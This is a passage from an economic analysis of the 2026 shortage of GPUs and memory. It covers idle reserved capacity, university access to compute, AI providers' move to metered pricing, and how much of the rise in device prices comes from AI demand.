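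Nvidia's rental guarantees are meant to solve this problem, but neoclouds give up some revenue in return for being able to borrow. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, a neocloud charges its customers $6.75 an hour and Nvidia guarantees $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23. That leaves the neocloud with $5.52, or 18% less revenue that year. Small customers benefit if the GPUs would otherwise not have existed or would have gone to a hyperscaler.

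### Reserved and idle

Some GPUs sat mostly idle even though they were scarce. The consulting firm BCG reports that data centres had a vacancy rate of 1% and that customers had committed to about 92% of new capacity before it was built. It also cites an estimate by Cast.AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, that some companies use as little as 5% of the GPU capacity they rent or own. That is an extreme case, and BCG thinks leading AI laboratories use much more of theirs. At 5% use, a GPU that rents for $2.35 an hour costs $47 per hour of useful work.

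Companies keep idle GPUs because paying for them can be cheaper than giving them up, if giving up a reservation means waiting five months for another. Each company that does so makes the queue longer for the others, which gives them more reason to do the same. A shortage can therefore look worse than the need for computing would justify.

Resale would help, but many reservations are hard to transfer. According to BCG, holders can often recover money only by selling capacity back to the original provider. In October 2026 Jasper Zhang, who runs the computing company Hyperbolic, proposed a market in unused reservations (EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026)). Zhang argued that a company can hedge against changing rents and still be stuck with machines it doesn't need. Hyperbolic stands to gain from such a market, but he is correct, because the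 planned futures settle in cash rather than by transferring capacity.

Some customers already resell computing informally. SemiAnalysis heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters in the spring, when GPUs were scarcest. In *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, McKay (2026) reports that by December one broker described a well-known start-up that was reselling computing even though its main business earned tens of millions of dollars a month. McKay also reports that prices for multi-year rentals had fallen considerably.

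This may not have ended the shortage for small renters. Stevens (2026), in *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity*, describes start-ups that now care more about response times and adding GPUs at short notice than about whether a provider has chips. But the report comes from a CoreWeave event, where satisfied customers are more likely to speak. The start-ups that turned to buying chips in November were still struggling to find capacity. A sublet that becomes available this week also doesn't help a company that has to promise its customers a service for a year.

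### Universities and public researchers

Academics had little access to advanced GPUs even before the 2026 shortage. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources three out of five or lower, and only about 10% had access to H100s. Many could use one to eight GPUs for a few days at a time. The sample is small, and researchers who were short of GPUs may have been more willing to answer. GPU rents were falling in 2024, so the survey is evidence of a long-standing gap, not of how AI companies' later orders affected universities.

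Serious work is still possible with limited access to GPUs. The same researchers found that they could reproduce Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days on four GPUs. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. More efficient training reduced the total from 192 GPU-days to 72. A university can therefore often make do with fewer GPUs by training for longer, but a doctoral student who waits 18 days for each result can run only about 20 such experiments a year.

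When GPU rents rise, universities with fixed budgets can rent fewer hours. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, so the same grant bought about 28% fewer hours. A university also can't easily sign a five-year contract when its funding comes in shorter grants. One that already owns its GPUs is protected until it has to replace them.

Public programmes give researchers computing time for free or below the market price. The US National Science Foundation has led a pilot of the National AI Research Resource since January 2024, through which researchers apply for time on government machines and machines donated by companies. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol is large for a public research machine, with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, but a single 50-megawatt contract of the kind AI laboratories sign covers more than four times as many GPUs, and newer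 ones. India subsidises time on its national pool of GPUs, which brings the hourly price below a dollar.

Demand for free computing exceeds supply, so these programmes also ration it, but committees choose applicants by the quality or public value of their projects instead of their credit rating. A researcher with a good proposal and no money can have a much better chance of getting a GPU this way than on the market, but the process is slow for urgent projects.

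### Usage limits and metered prices

Most AI users never rent a GPU, so a shortage affects them through the services they subscribe to. A company that charges a flat monthly fee can't raise the price whenever demand exceeds its computing capacity. BCG describes how providers instead limited the number of requests, delayed them or slowed the service. These measures rationed the service while users kept paying the same fee.

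In 2026 some providers began charging by use, while others set or tightened limits on it. According to BCG, Anthropic started moving business customers in April to a fee of $20 per user plus a charge for every token, and explicitly linked the change to the shortage of computing. OpenAI moved its coding product Codex from per-message to per-token pricing the same month. The coding service Windsurf replaced its credits with hard weekly limits in March, and GitHub tightened the limits on its coding assistant, Copilot, in April.

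Metering helps some users and hurts others. Suppose two employees each have a $100 monthly subscription, and one uses $20 of computing a month while the other uses $400. The provider loses $220 a month on the pair. If it instead charges each a $20 monthly fee plus the cost of their usage, the light user pays $40 and the heavy user $420. The light user saves money, and the heavy user can keep working, whereas a usage limit would have stopped them. Metering hurts people who need a lot of computing for their work and can't pay for it. It doesn't necessarily leave small customers worse off than large ones, whereas a neocloud's demand for prepayment does.

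Metering probably has causes besides the shortage. AI agents can work for hours on one instruction, so the gap between light and heavy users has grown, and a flat fee would have become hard to sustain even with plentiful GPUs. If providers bring back generous flat fees when computing is cheap again, that will be better evidence that the shortage was the main cause.

BCG expects token prices to start changing with supply and demand next, as electricity prices do. Customers who can run their work overnight would pay less than those who need an answer at nine in the morning. But not every user is running into a limit. McKay cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and the payments company Ramp showing that spending on AI has stalled, partly because tokens have become cheaper without a matching rise in use.

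### How much of this is due to AI

Device prices could have risen for other reasons. Memory makers had cut back after the last slump, governments had raised tariffs, and consumers had less to spend. Each of these would affect prices and sales differently.

Phone makers are selling fewer phones at much higher prices, which means phones have become more expensive to supply. If weak consumer demand were the main cause of the drop in sales, prices would be lower. IDC even expects total phone revenue to rise 1.9% in 2027. Some consumers are certainly buying less because of inflation, which Baburajan lists among the causes, but much of what reports call weak demand is people reacting to the higher prices.

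Tariffs are also a poor explanation. An American tariff raises prices mainly in the United States, while phone sales have fallen most steeply in emerging markets. Tariffs can't explain why memory rose from 20% to 54% of the component cost of a cheap phone, since a general tariff would raise the cost of the other parts too. Baburajan reports that processors and some other components have become more expensive, but by less than memory has.

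Memory makers' caution is a more serious alternative explanation. ICTbusiness' *Memory Costs Will Reduce PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026* attributes the shortage to both the shift of capacity to AI products and years of low investment after the pandemic boom ended. IDC expected DRAM supply to grow 16% in 2026, which it called below the historical norm. If normal growth would have been 20%, there would have been about 3% more memory. Even that small difference could raise prices a lot, because buyers in a shortage hardly reduce their purchases when prices rise. If a 10% price increase makes them buy only 1% less, losing that 3% of supply raises the price by about 40%.

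An increase of 40% is still far short of sixfold. HBM also took supply from conventional DRAM. TrendForce estimates that HBM's share of DRAM wafers rises from 18% to 22% during 2026, which leaves about 5% less capacity for everything else. On the same assumption about buyers, that would raise prices by about 65%. Together, the two effects would slightly more than double the price of conventional DRAM. Most of the remaining rise presumably came from cloud companies buying conventional memory for their servers, but the split depends heavily on how buyers respond to price, which nobody knows well.

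I think AI demand is the main cause of the price rise, and that memory makers' earlier caution about investing made it considerably larger. The most convincing evidence for the role of AI demand is TrendForce's mistaken forecast in September 2025 that DRAM prices would soon fall. The industry already knew about the low investment, the tariffs and consumer demand, but cloud companies' orders grew in the following weeks. In December, IDC (2025) attributed the shortage partly to memory makers moving capacity from consumer electronics to AI data centres. With more factories, the same orders would have harmed phone buyers less.

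### What large orders do for everyone else

Large orders may also help other buyers in the long run. They pay for factories and data centres that would not otherwise exist, and when large buyers move on to newer chips, smaller buyers can use the older ones.

For example, H100 rents fell after the 2023 shortage, partly because the first boom had financed more capacity. A start-up that could wait got far cheaper computing, but the benefit took about two years to arrive and didn't last long.

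The new boom involves much more financing. Nishball and colleagues expect debt for AI infrastructure to exceed $7 trillion by 2029. So far, five-year contracts with large customers secure most of this debt. Those contracts get data centres built, but they also reserve the GPUs for those customers. When a hyperscaler rents an entire new data centre for five years, small renters benefit only if it would otherwise have outbid them for GPUs elsewhere. That is plausible, since laboratories that ran short of GPUs in early 2026 turned to the shorter contracts that start-ups normally use.

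Customers' deposits and guaranteed purchases make it safer for memory makers to build new factories, but IDC expects the new output to go to AI and servers before phones and PCs. It expects little relief before the second half of 2028 and forecasts an average phone price of $685 for that year, slightly more than in 2027. China Daily reported that Nabila Popal of IDC doesn't expect memory to return to its 2025 price even after the crisis. Hunt reports that analysts don't expect PC sales to rebound even if AI demand cools.

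The supply of used chips has been unreliable. AI laboratories kept their old H100s in early 2026, so other buyers could not get them. More capacity became available in November, but Parekh expects some of it to go to frontier laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so small renters may have to compete with the largest buyers for it.

Used accelerators also help only customers who want accelerators. A cloud company can rent an old H100 to a start-up or a university for years, but a phone maker can't reuse the HBM inside it.
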